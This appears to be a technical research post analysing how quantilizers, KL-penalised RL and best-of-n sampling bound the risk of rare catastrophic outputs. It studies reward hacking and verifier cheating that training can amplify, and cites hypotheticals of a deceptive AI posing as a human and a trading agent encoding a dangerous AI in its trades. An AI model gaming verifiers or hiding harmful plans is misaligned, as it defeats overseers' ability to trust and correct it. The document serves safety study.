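On LessWrong, one reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected to its aim, saying the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something a person couldn't. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to future ones, past behaviour should be a good guide to normal behaviour too. The answer was that people can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they wouldn't take the steps towards it themselves. This seems right, and it means that any base distribution made from human behaviour gives up some ability in exchange for its guarantee.

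A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where tiny changes fool a classifier, and suggested also applying the KL penalty to high-level summaries of the text. Summarising can't increase a KL divergence, so a summary penalty based on the same model would add little unless it had a tighter limit. A separately trained model of summaries might do more.

### Whether a good predictor leaves anything to select from

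A quantilizer needs a base distribution with some spread, and it is unclear where that spread should come from when γ̂ predicts one person. A very good predictor may put almost all its probability on one action. The distribution is wider when the predictor is poor, but the extra spread reflects what the model failed to learn more than the person's range of reasonable choices.

Suppose a model gives a person's likely action a probability of 0.9999, and every other action ranks higher. A 0.01-quantilizer still takes the likely action 99% of the time, so it hardly improves on imitation. With q = 0.0001, it chooses only from the other actions, and the model may have given more of that remaining probability to actions the person would never take than to ones they would.

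A limited model can also assign probability to the wrong actions. If a driver steers either left or right around a tree, and the model can only represent a single bell-shaped spread, the best fit may be centred on the tree. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, found this kind of problem in methods that learn from a fixed record and try to stay close to it. The methods might still select actions absent from the record because their policy models could not represent varied behaviour. The proposed fix is structured much like a quantilizer, with an expressive model that generates likely actions and a separate model that evaluates them. It matched or outperformed the leading methods of the time on standard control tasks, though more expressive models don't remove errors that come from missing data.

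One answer to the doubt is that a person could have acted differently for reasons that have little to do with judgement, such as which idea came to mind first. An engineer could vary such circumstances, for example by reordering a list of options or mentioning random words beforehand, and use the resulting range of predicted actions as the base distribution. Even a perfect predictor's predictions would then vary. But some changes in circumstances also change which action is sensible, as temperature affects whether to wear a jacket, so the method would probably need a different design for each kind of task.

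A broad base distribution may also be harder for a model to learn. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) reports that the more ambiguous a next-token distribution is, the harder it is for a neural network to learn accurately. LeBrun and colleagues, who looked at whole sequences, found that models did better on artificial languages with more varied text. The studies measured different things, so they may not conflict, but neither is a reason to assume that a model of a broad base distribution will be accurate in the distribution's rarest parts.

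A simpler obstacle on some tasks is that an AI may be able to solve a problem, such as a Sudoku, by methods a person would never use but be unable to imitate how a person solves it. Its model of the person then rarely produces a correct solution, so a quantilizer built on that model rarely finds one unless q is very small.

### The safety of the training data

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a base distribution made by prompting a language model to describe how a good person would carry out a task. The model may instead describe someone who only believes they are good. Jermyn worries that as q falls, the selected samples may come from increasingly unusual characters, including a deceptive AI posing as a capable human.

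A commenter replied that the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering is probably unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution itself is unsafe. On this view, quantilizers are for cases where the data are safe and the task requires little filtering, and they are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from a generative model.

The reply holds for data collected indiscriminately. If one in 1,000 examples describes a harmful action, even a perfectly trained 0.01-quantilizer may choose such actions 10% of the time. Learning error matters more once the data are clean. If harmful actions have a base probability of 10⁻⁹, an error of only 10⁻⁶ nats can raise the quantilizer's risk a thousandfold. Filtering the data doesn't correct this error, since maximum-likelihood training hardly penalises it.

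Another commenter suggested feeding an agent's selected outputs back into the generative model, so that what it produces as ordinary good work gradually improves. Jermyn doubted that gradual change would make this safe. The bound supports this doubt because each round changes the base distribution. If a model learns perfectly from the outputs of a 0.1-quantilizer and a second 0.1-quantilizer selects from that model, the expected cost can reach 100 times that of the original people. A third round can raise the factor to 1,000.

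## Errors over long outputs and repeated decisions

A language model chooses its output one token at a time, and an agent may make thousands of decisions in a row. A small error in each choice can become a large one over the whole sequence, and how the error grows depends on how it is measured.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so density ratios multiply. KL divergences add, averaged over the histories that the agent produces, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For total variation, if two agents run side by side so that they agree as often as possible, and the probability that they first differ at any given step is at most ε, then the probability that they have differed by step T is at most T·ε.

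| Measure | Limit at each step | Limit over T steps | Example with T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | M | Mᵀ | 1.01 becomes about 21,000 |
| KL divergence | d | T·d | 0.001 nats becomes 1 nat |
| Total variation | ε | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, at most T·ε | 0.001 becomes 0.63 |
| Excess mass | δ above M | at most T·δ above Mᵀ | 10⁻⁶ above 1.01 becomes 0.001 above 21,000 |

For rare harms, limiting the density ratio to 21,000 gives a better guarantee than limiting the divergence to 1 nat, even though the number is much larger. Suppose the one-in-a-billion catastrophe is a complete output of 1,000 tokens. An agent whose density ratio never exceeds 1.01 on any token produces it with probability at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the expected cost is at most 21. If all we know is that the agent stays within 0.001 nats per token, it could produce the catastrophe about 6% of the time, with an expected cost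 of about 59,000.

To keep the factor for the whole output at 100, the ratio on each of the 1,000 tokens would have to stay below about 1.0046, which allows almost no selection at any one token.

### Quantilizing each choice separately

Taylor illustrated the problem with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5%.

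An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws both numbers between 0.875 and 1. Those pairs form a square with 1/64 of the base probability, so the density ratio is 64. An agent that quantilizes the pair draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, so its ratio is 8. If all the cost lies in the small square, the first agent's expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution, and the second agent's is 8 times.

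The first agent earns more on average, 1.875 compared with 1.667. But to bring its factor down to 8, it would have to use q = 0.354 in each game and would then earn only 1.646.

With T separate choices, the factor in the cost bound is (1/q)ᵀ, because the agent can give an action 1/q times its base probability at every choice. Suppose a disaster happens only if ten independent decisions all fall within a particular 1% of ordinary actions, so its base probability is 10⁻²⁰. If those actions are also the top-scoring 1% at each decision, an agent that applies a 0.01-quantilizer to each decision always causes the disaster.

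Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q, but it spreads a single round of selection over all the agent's choices. In 100 of Taylor's number games with q = 0.01, the agent would average about 0.58 per game, compared with 0.995 if it quantilized each game separately.

### When costs add up

Quantilizing each choice separately is much safer if the total cost is the sum of the individual choices' costs. Each expected cost rises by a factor of at most 1/q, so their sum does too, however many choices there are. This assumes that earlier choices don't change the situations in which the agent makes later ones.

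Adding up the costs of separate decisions also assumes that no harm comes from their combination. Taylor's counterexample is an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, where the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each trade as a bit and, after a million bits, runs the file as a program. The AI chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI. No single trade has a density ratio above 2, so under the additive assumption the trader would be at most twice as costly as coin tossing, but the density ratio of the whole sequence is 2 to the power of a million.

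Taylor did not think that separate quantilizers would do this. The example shows that an agent can satisfy the additive version of the cost bound and still be catastrophic. Taylor left open whether some intermediate condition would allow separate quantilizers but rule out the trader.

For separate quantilizers, the factor depends on how many choices a single harm involves. If the cost is a sum of terms that each involve at most k independent choices, the same proof gives a factor of (1/q)ᵏ. With q = 0.01 and harms that need two choices, the factor is 10,000, however long the run is.

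Approximation error also depends on the form of the cost. Suppose that, at every choice, the agent's excess mass over κ times the quantilizer's distribution is at most δ. Without any assumption about how costs combine, T separate choices give

E_P[c] ≤ (κ/q)ᵀ·E_γ[c] + C·T·δ,

where C caps the cost of the whole run. With κ = 1.1 and 100 choices, the proportional error alone multiplies the bound by about 14,000. If costs add up, the factor is only κ/q, and C in the second term becomes the cap on a single choice's cost. Suppose each of 1,000 decisions carries its own one-in-a-billion catastrophe. The base distribution's expected cost is 1, and that of exact quantilizers is at most 100. A total variation error of 10⁻⁷ per decision raises this limit to 200, the same doubling as for one decision.

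An agent that quantilizes whole outputs from a learned model is more exposed to the model's errors, because they build up over the tokens before selection multiplies them. If the model overstates each token's probability by up to 1%, the factor in the cost bound for 1,000 tokens at q = 0.01 is 2.1 million instead of 100. If the model instead has an excess mass of δ per token, the error term is C·T·δ/q. In the catastrophe example, δ must be at most 10⁻¹² to keep that term to 0.1.

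### Quantilal control

Even when costs are additive, a quantilizer's expected cost can exceed 1/q times the reference policy's if one choice leads to the next. For example, a robot might incur cost only for time spent in a dangerous room, which it reaches by picking a particular door at each of three successive choices. If the reference policy picks each of those doors 1% of the time, it reaches the room once in a million runs, but a robot that applies a 0.01-quantilizer at each choice may reach it every time.

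Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to such cases with a method she calls quantilal control. It uses a finite Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states and actions where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In each state, the agent receives a known reward minus η times an unknown penalty. The penalty is never negative, depends only on the state, and averages at most 1 under the reference policy. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over all such penalties.

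Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and let σ be the reference policy. As in Taylor's argument for a single choice, the opponent puts the whole penalty where the ratio to the reference policy is largest, so the agent maximises

(average reward under π) − η·(largest Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)).

The ratio now compares time spent in states instead of probabilities of actions. With a limit of 100 on this ratio, the robot would reach the dangerous room in at most one run in 10,000. Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which the reward overstates true utility under the reference policy. The guaranteed result is then also a lower limit on true utility.

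Kosoy proves that there is always a best policy that depends only on the time and the current state. With the usual geometric discounting, it depends only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomise. An algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

The proofs assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state, and that the penalty adds up over time. The guarantee would cover the stock-trading example if each state included the record of trades so far. But there could be up to 2 to the power of a million such records, so a polynomial algorithm would not help.

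### Later work on state visits

The closest later work limits an average of these ratios instead of the largest one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward under the reference policy. They measure how far a new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's by the χ² divergence, which is the average density ratio under the new policy minus 1. If the proxy reward rises by G, the true reward rises by at least

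(G − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r,

where each reward is in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy.

They also prove that penalising differences in action probabilities can't give such a guarantee. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one with a higher proxy reward. A second policy doubles that chance. The action probabilities differ very little at each step, but of the total time spent in these two states, the share spent in the bad one rises from a half to about two thirds. For any standard way of measuring and scaling the action penalty, there is a version of this example in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls.

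For plain text generation, the per-token KL penalty is enough to control the KL divergence of the states visited, because each partial text can arise in only one way. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that it won't be enough for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Their experiments support penalising visits. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) on true reward, and unrestricted training on the proxy scored −599. The best χ² penalty on actions scored −74.8, while the best one on visits scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Both penalty results use the weight that worked best. A designer who can't see the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way.

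A suitable penalty weight may not exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that exploits the proxy. With a χ² penalty and one type of policy, such a weight existed for all ten training runs in one small gridworld but for no runs in three others. With another type of policy, it existed for 0% to 60% of runs.

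Rare harms also prevent anyone from measuring the correlation reliably. Suppose the proxy has a variance of 1 and captures everything except the one-in-a-billion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds about 1,000 to the variance of the true reward, so the correlation is only about 0.03. A sample of a million decisions would almost certainly miss the catastrophe and show a correlation of 1, for which the formula requires no penalty.

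*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a worst-case game similar to Kosoy's. It estimates the ratios by training a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, or by counting visits where states and actions are discrete. Neither method can estimate the ratio well for a state that the reference policy visits once in a billion steps.

### How copying error grows with the horizon

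Engineers often train a policy by behaviour cloning, fitting it to a record of an expert's actions. The classical worry is that one mistake takes the policy into situations absent from the record, where it keeps making mistakes. If rewards are at most 1 per step, an error rate of ε per step can then reduce total reward by up to about ε·H² over a run of H steps (the horizon).

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary maximum-likelihood training can avoid this growth. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all possible runs of (√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the probabilities that the learned policy and the expert give to a run. With N candidate policies and n recorded runs, this distance is at most 2·ln(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, and the horizon H doesn't appear in the bound. If the expert never randomises,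 the expected loss of reward is at most 8R·ln(2N/δ)/n, where R is the maximum total reward of a run. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learned policies did not get worse as runs got longer.

The result assumes that the expert is one of the candidate policies. If none of them matches the expert exactly, the error can grow with H again. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases where the best candidate is at squared distance ε² from the expert, but training selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²·H. They prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this in general.

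Copying a careful person without their slips is harder still. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a record in which random errors replace some of the expert's actions. The number of runs needed to match the error-free expert from such a record can grow exponentially with H, the number of steps per run. If 1% of actions are errors, only about one run in 23,000 completes 1,000 steps without an error. The number needed grows only polynomially when the learner can ask the same error-prone expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches.

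Robots pose a different difficulty because their actions vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that if the learned policy is smooth and doesn't randomise, error can grow exponentially with H, even in systems that recover from small disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the worst of this growth. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that rounding actions to a finite set adds an error that grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the rounded policy changes smoothly with the state.

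None of these guarantees covers unbounded costs. The guarantees by Foster and colleagues and by Sriraman and colleagues scale with R. Rohatgi and colleagues use quality scores between 0 and 1, and the two robotics papers assume bounded costs or rewards at each step. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), which analyses agents that work in a computer terminal, also assumes a maximum loss.

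Guarantees on squared Hellinger distance cover rare costs, but only with very large records. If an event has probability b under the expert and the squared Hellinger distance is h², its probability under the copy is at most (√b + h)². Suppose there are only N = 220 candidate policies and the guarantee has a δ = 1% chance of failing, so that ln(N/δ) is about 10. With a million recorded runs, a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the expert could have a probability as high as 2 × 10⁻⁵ under the copy, 20,000 times the expert's probability. A 0.01-quantilizer built on that copy could multiply this by another hundred. Guaranteeing that the copy at most doubles the expert's risk would take about 117 billion recorded runs.

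## Policies trained to replace the selection

A policy trained to produce high-scoring outputs needs only one draw per decision, but its construction does not limit its density ratio. Any limit has to come from the training objective and from how close training gets to the objective's optimum.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the stages before KL-penalised training of a language model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, which gives the reference policy. They then fit the reward model to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker, or verifier, often replaces the reward model.

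### The optimum of KL-regularised training

Fix one prompt. Let π₀ be the reference policy, r(y) the reward for answer y, and β > 0 the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Let Z be the average of e^(r(y)/β) over answers from π₀, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z. When this replaces r in the objective, π₀ cancels:

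J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. π* is the exponential reweighting that Taylor's family of agents produces at α = 1.

The density ratio of π* is e^(r(y)/β)/Z. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so the ratio is at most e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. π* comes close to it when almost all of the reference policy's answers score 0 and a very rare one scores 1. If the one-in-a-billion catastrophe is the only action with a reward of 1, π* takes it with probability 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, for an expected cost of 22, compared with at most 0.1 for an exact 0.01-quantilizer.

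The limit is lower when the reference policy already scores well. If its average reward is 0.5, no ratio exceeds e⁵, or about 148. An engineer would need to set β to at least 0.22 to guarantee a ratio of at most 100 whatever the average reward.

A bounded reward therefore gives the exact optimum a true cost bound, with e^(1/β) in place of 1/q. But many reward models have no maximum score. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy and β = 0.1, estimating Z to a useful accuracy would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The optimum then raises the average reward by ten standard deviations, to a level the reference policy reaches about once in 10²³ answers, and the optimum's density ratio has no upper limit. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward make the problem worse.

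### Percentile rewards

An engineer can obtain a much better limit by replacing each reward with its percentile, u(y), the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. If ties are rare, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π₀, so Z can be calculated exactly. Matrenok and colleagues give Z = β·(e^(1/β) − 1), and the density ratio is therefore very nearly

(1/β)·e^(−(1−u)/β).

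With β = 0.1, the ratio is 10 for the best answer, 3.7 at the 90th percentile and 0.07 at the median. Using percentiles instead of raw rewards lowers the largest possible ratio from 22,000 to 10 with the same penalty weight. Percentiles prevent one answer from scoring far above all the others, as it can with a raw reward, because a tenth of the reference policy's answers always score above 0.9.

The next table compares this optimum with two other policies whose largest ratio is also 10.

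| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL divergence from π₀, in nats | Chance of outscoring a fresh draw from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 |
| Percentile reward, β = 0.1 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.900 |

If the catastrophic action ranks first, all three policies take it with probability 10⁻⁸. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* proves that the percentile optimum has the highest win rate of any policy with the same KL divergence, and that best-of-n's win rate is never more than one percentage point lower. The quantilizer has the highest win rate of any policy with the same largest ratio, so an engineer who cares about the cost bound would prefer it.

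*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is an optimum of the KL-regularised objective when the reward is the logarithm of the percentile and β = 1/(n − 1), with a small correction for repeated answers. A different transformation of the reward gives the quantilizer. If the reward is 1 for answers in the top 1% and 0 for the rest, and β = 0.1, the largest ratio of the optimum's probabilities to the base policy's is 99.6, and answers below the cut-off receive less than 0.5% of the optimum's probability.

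### Pass-or-fail rewards

A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer gives a reward of this last kind, except that nobody chooses the cut-off. If a share w of the reference policy's answers pass, the optimum's density ratio on every passing answer is

e^(1/β)/(1 − w + w·e^(1/β)).

The ratio for passing answers is always below 1/w. As β shrinks, it tends to 1/w, and the ratio for failing answers tends to zero. In the limit, the policy is the reference policy conditioned on passing, which is an exact quantilizer with q = w.

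The difficulty of the prompt sets q, the fraction of answers that pass. If one answer in 1,000 passes, the expected cost can approach 1,000 times that of the base policy, so the guarantee is weakest on the hardest problems.

The optimum multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, whether the answer is correct or the verifier accepted it by mistake. The share of cheating among passing answers therefore stays the same for every β, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) explain in *Wrong the Same Way*. Cheating can still become far more frequent, because the policy passes more often. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and cheats once in 10,000. Cheats make up about 9% of its passing answers, so a policy that always passes, with the same share, cheats about 9% of the time. That is about 900 times as often as the reference policy.

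Averages over many prompts can also be misleading. Li and colleagues point out that pure filtering can raise the share of cheating among passing answers pooled from all prompts, because training adds the most passing answers on the prompts where few passed before. In their experiment, this effect alone would raise that share by 5.7 percentage points.

### Moving the reference policy

All these limits are relative to the reference policy used in training, which developers often replace between rounds. Matrenok and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama 3 models in several rounds with β = 0.1, updating the reference policy each time. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) similarly updates the reference policy when training image generators, because a fixed one increasingly holds back learning.

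As with repeated quantilizing, the largest ratios can multiply across rounds. With pass-or-fail training, however, the exact optimum's largest ratio never exceeds 1/w, regardless of the number of rounds, because once every answer passes, further rounds change nothing.

### Why a trained network can miss the optimum

The objective also penalises some dangerous errors very little. By the equation for J(π), a policy's score falls short of the best possible score by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). Suppose that, with the percentile reward and β = 0.1, a policy takes the catastrophic action one time in 1,000 and otherwise copies π*. Its KL divergence from π* is about 0.0105 nats, so its score is only about 0.001 below the best on a reward scale from 0 to 1, a gap too small to notice on a training curve. But its expected cost is about 1,000, while the optimum's is at most 0.01.

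The trainer must also estimate the penalty from sampled outputs, which may never include the catastrophic action. Until the action appears, its probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other outputs. *BoNBoN Alignment* warns that the policy may learn to exploit errors in the estimated KL divergence. In its experiments, two common training methods nearly doubled average answer length when tuned to match BoNBoN's win rate, and the estimated divergence did not reflect the change well.

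Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training, clips the density ratio between the new policy and the policy from just before the update. It does not clip the ratio to the reference policy, so small changes can accumulate over thousands of updates. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that when training uses samples from a different policy, the ratio for a single token has no upper limit, so a few tokens that were unlikely under the sampling policy can dominate an update.

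Unlike the filter, gradient training doesn't preserve the relative probabilities of passing answers, even when a verifier gives them the same reward. Li and colleagues show that, in a simple policy with separate parameters for each prompt, the more probable of two passing answers becomes more probable relative to the other until the policy produces only passing answers. If training stops before the KL-regularised optimum or uses no KL penalty, the policy can therefore produce passing answers in different proportions from the reference policy.

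Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when the share of cheats grows, based on the sum of two effects. The first can push the share up or down, depending on whether the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour cheats over correct answers. The second always pushes it up and, for a given set of gradients, is proportional to the current share of cheats, so cheating can reinforce itself. They also prove that no one can tell from the training record whether the share is growing if the record's only information about correctness comes from the verifier, because swapping which accepted answers are truly correct would leave the record unchanged. A KL penalty uses no other information about correctness, so it can't guarantee less cheating without also risking fewer correct answers.

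### Parameters shared across prompts

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a setting small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. Their prompts were 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings. The policy was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 100,000 parameters.

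The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string on every prompt. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's error rate constant. They had planted the wrong strings in the model's initial training. After that training, the model was right 44% of the time, and the wrong strings made up 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted. They then trained it for 400 steps without a KL penalty, repeating each condition with ten random seeds.

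When each prompt had its own wrong string, the share of cheating fell to 2.5% and accuracy rose to 97.4%. When all prompts accepted the same string, the share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. Final shares ranged widely, from 2% to 56%, and their median of 11% was below the starting share. The evidence for amplification is much clearer at three times the learning rate, where the share rose for all ten seeds, by an average of 60 percentage points. Under GRPO, an algorithm commonly used for training on verifier rewards, it rose by 66 points.

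Training on each prompt raises a wrong string's probability if that prompt's verifier accepts the string and lowers it if the verifier rejects it. The effect is stronger on prompts where the model is more likely to produce the string. When prompts share parameters, these effects combine, so training on the other prompts counteracts the increase for a string that only one verifier accepts, but not for a string that every verifier accepts.

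To test this, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The relationship between cheating and the number of prompts sharing a string almost disappeared. When all prompts accepted the same string, the separate copies reduced the share of cheating by 9 points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

In the worst case, under plain gradient descent, cheats made up all the passing answers and accuracy fell to zero. Each wrong string started with a probability of about 3%, so a string that took over completely would have a density ratio of about 30. On a prompt where half of the initial answers passed, the filter would have limited that ratio to 2.

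A KL penalty moved the policy back towards the filter, but this wasn't always an improvement. Where each prompt had its own wrong string, a penalty with β = 0.3 returned the share of cheating to its initial level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A strong penalty also keeps rejected answers more likely, which probably explains part of that loss.

The number of errors in a verifier poorly predicted how much damage they did. In another test, the researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the string that all prompts shared led to higher accuracy than removing the 64 separate strings, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one.

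Earlier studies of language models have produced conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning amplifies cheating or merely inherits it. Li and colleagues suggest that those studies may have involved cheats of different breadth, but they have not tested this on a language model. Their experiment does show that gradient training can produce results far from the filter's, in either direction, even when the verifier never changes.

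### What measurements on language models show

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares trained language models with their base models at the token positions where the two disagree most. After training with an algorithm called DAPO, about 5% of the trained model's top choices at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model. After training with SimpleRL, almost none did. If a token has a probability below 0.01 under the base model and the trained model gives it 0.5, the density ratio for that token alone is above 50.

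*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) sums log density ratios over an agent's whole run, and the cost bound concerns this sum. Its single-step results look reassuring. The base model assigned an average negative log-probability of 12.20 to the trained agent's actions and 10.25 to its own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially.

However, small differences add up over a run. If the trained agent's actions were no more varied than the base model's, its log density ratio averaged at least 1.95 per action. That assumption is plausible, since *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs steadily less diverse. At 1.95 per action, a run of 20 actions would have a typical density ratio of about 10¹⁷. A ratio that large on ordinary runs would leave no useful cost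 bound for whole runs, even if the rarest actions had no higher ratios.

### Training a model to copy best-of-n

Another approach trains the policy to copy best-of-n, whose density ratio never exceeds n. A perfect copy would keep that limit and need only one draw per answer. Three methods from 2024 try this. They differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the trained policy π and the best-of-n distribution B.

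BOND minimises a weighted sum of KL(B‖π) and KL(π‖B). Sessa and colleagues found that equal weights reduced both divergences, while minimising only one left the other larger. Their practical version repeatedly trains the policy to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a slowly moving reference policy. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024, so the factor in the cost bound doubles each round. Google used this version to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

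BoNBoN combines two losses. One trains the policy on best-of-n samples, which minimises KL(B‖π). The other compares the best and worst of the n samples, and pushes the gap between their log density ratios towards its theoretical average under best-of-n. Used alone, the second loss allows the policy to make both samples less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Adding the first loss helps to prevent this, but the result shows that a method aimed at best-of-n can move probability to outputs that nobody sampled.

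Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train a policy π to minimise KL(π‖B), where B is the best-of-n distribution. On film reviews and summaries, their policy came closer to real best-of-n than the other trained policies did, but still fell short of it.

QRPO, a method from Matrenok and colleagues, instead trains a policy to approximate the percentile optimum. For each training answer, it calculates the optimum's log density ratio and minimises the squared difference between that target and the policy's log ratio. Even when the percentile estimate is poor, no target corresponds to a density ratio much above 1/β. But only answers in the training data have targets.

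The table shows how much each loss could miss. For the three copying methods, it assumes n = 100 and a catastrophic action that ranks first, so real best-of-100 takes it with probability 10⁻⁷. For QRPO, it assumes β = 0.1 and training answers drawn from the reference policy.

| Method | What training minimises | Error | Possible probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND, equal weights | ½·KL(B‖π) + ½·KL(π‖B) | 0.01 nats | 0.002 |
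| BoNBoN, first loss only | KL(B‖π) | 0.01 nats | 0.01 |
| Variational best-of-n | KL(π‖B) | 0.01 nats | 0.001 |
| QRPO | Squared error in β times the log density ratio | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

QRPO's loss is so permissive because the catastrophic action almost never appears among the training answers, and every other answer loses only a tenth of its probability.

None of the four papers reports whether the largest ratio stays near its intended limit. They report rewards, win rates, benchmark scores, answer lengths and KL divergences. The ratio is easy to compute for any given output, since both models give the output's probability. Matrenok and colleagues calculate it for test answers, multiplied by β, but only to see whether it rises with answer length. There is indirect evidence that their policies don't reach the optimum. In theory, replacing the percentile with its logarithm should hardly change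 the optimum when β is small, but in preliminary experiments the replacement slightly reduced performance. Matrenok and colleagues attribute such differences to the optimum being hard to reach.

Their best models were also mostly trained with very weak penalties. At β = 0.003, one of the values they tested, even the exact optimum could multiply an answer's probability by about 333.

Developers still use these methods for speed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a model for live voice conversations to copy best-of-n, because real selection can't begin until every candidate is complete. The model learns from pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates, so the loophole that BoNBoN found may apply to it too.

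Other recent work keeps the selection and trains the model to work better with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains the motive, which is that one round of copying makes a policy only as good as best-of-n from the original model. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) also trains a model for use with best-of-n. The factor of n from the final selection is then relative to the trained model, not the reference policy.

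## Heavy-tailed reward error

The best guarantees for KL-penalised training apply to rewards with a known range or to percentiles, and many reward models provide neither. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward has no maximum and contains errors, the guarantee a KL penalty can give depends on how often extreme errors occur.

Write the measured score, or *proxy reward*, as

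U = V + X,

where V is true utility and X is the error. All three vary from one output of the reference policy π₀ to the next. The error is *heavy-tailed* if, for every a > 0, however small,

e^(a·x)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A reward error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws such as x⁻² and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

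The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no finite bound for a heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues prove that no other argument from KL divergence alone could give one.

### A large gain for almost no KL divergence

The proof fixes a threshold t and a constant c, then constructs a new policy from π₀. It raises the total probability of outputs with error above t to c/t and scales down the probability of all other outputs so that the total stays at 1. Within each of the two groups, outputs keep their relative probabilities.

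Errors above t average more than t, so giving them total probability c/t adds at least about c to the mean error. Their original probability is negligible compared with c/t when t is large, because t·P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows whenever the error X has a finite mean.

The density ratio is the same for every output above the threshold, and these outputs contribute at most

(c/t)·ln(1/P(X > t))

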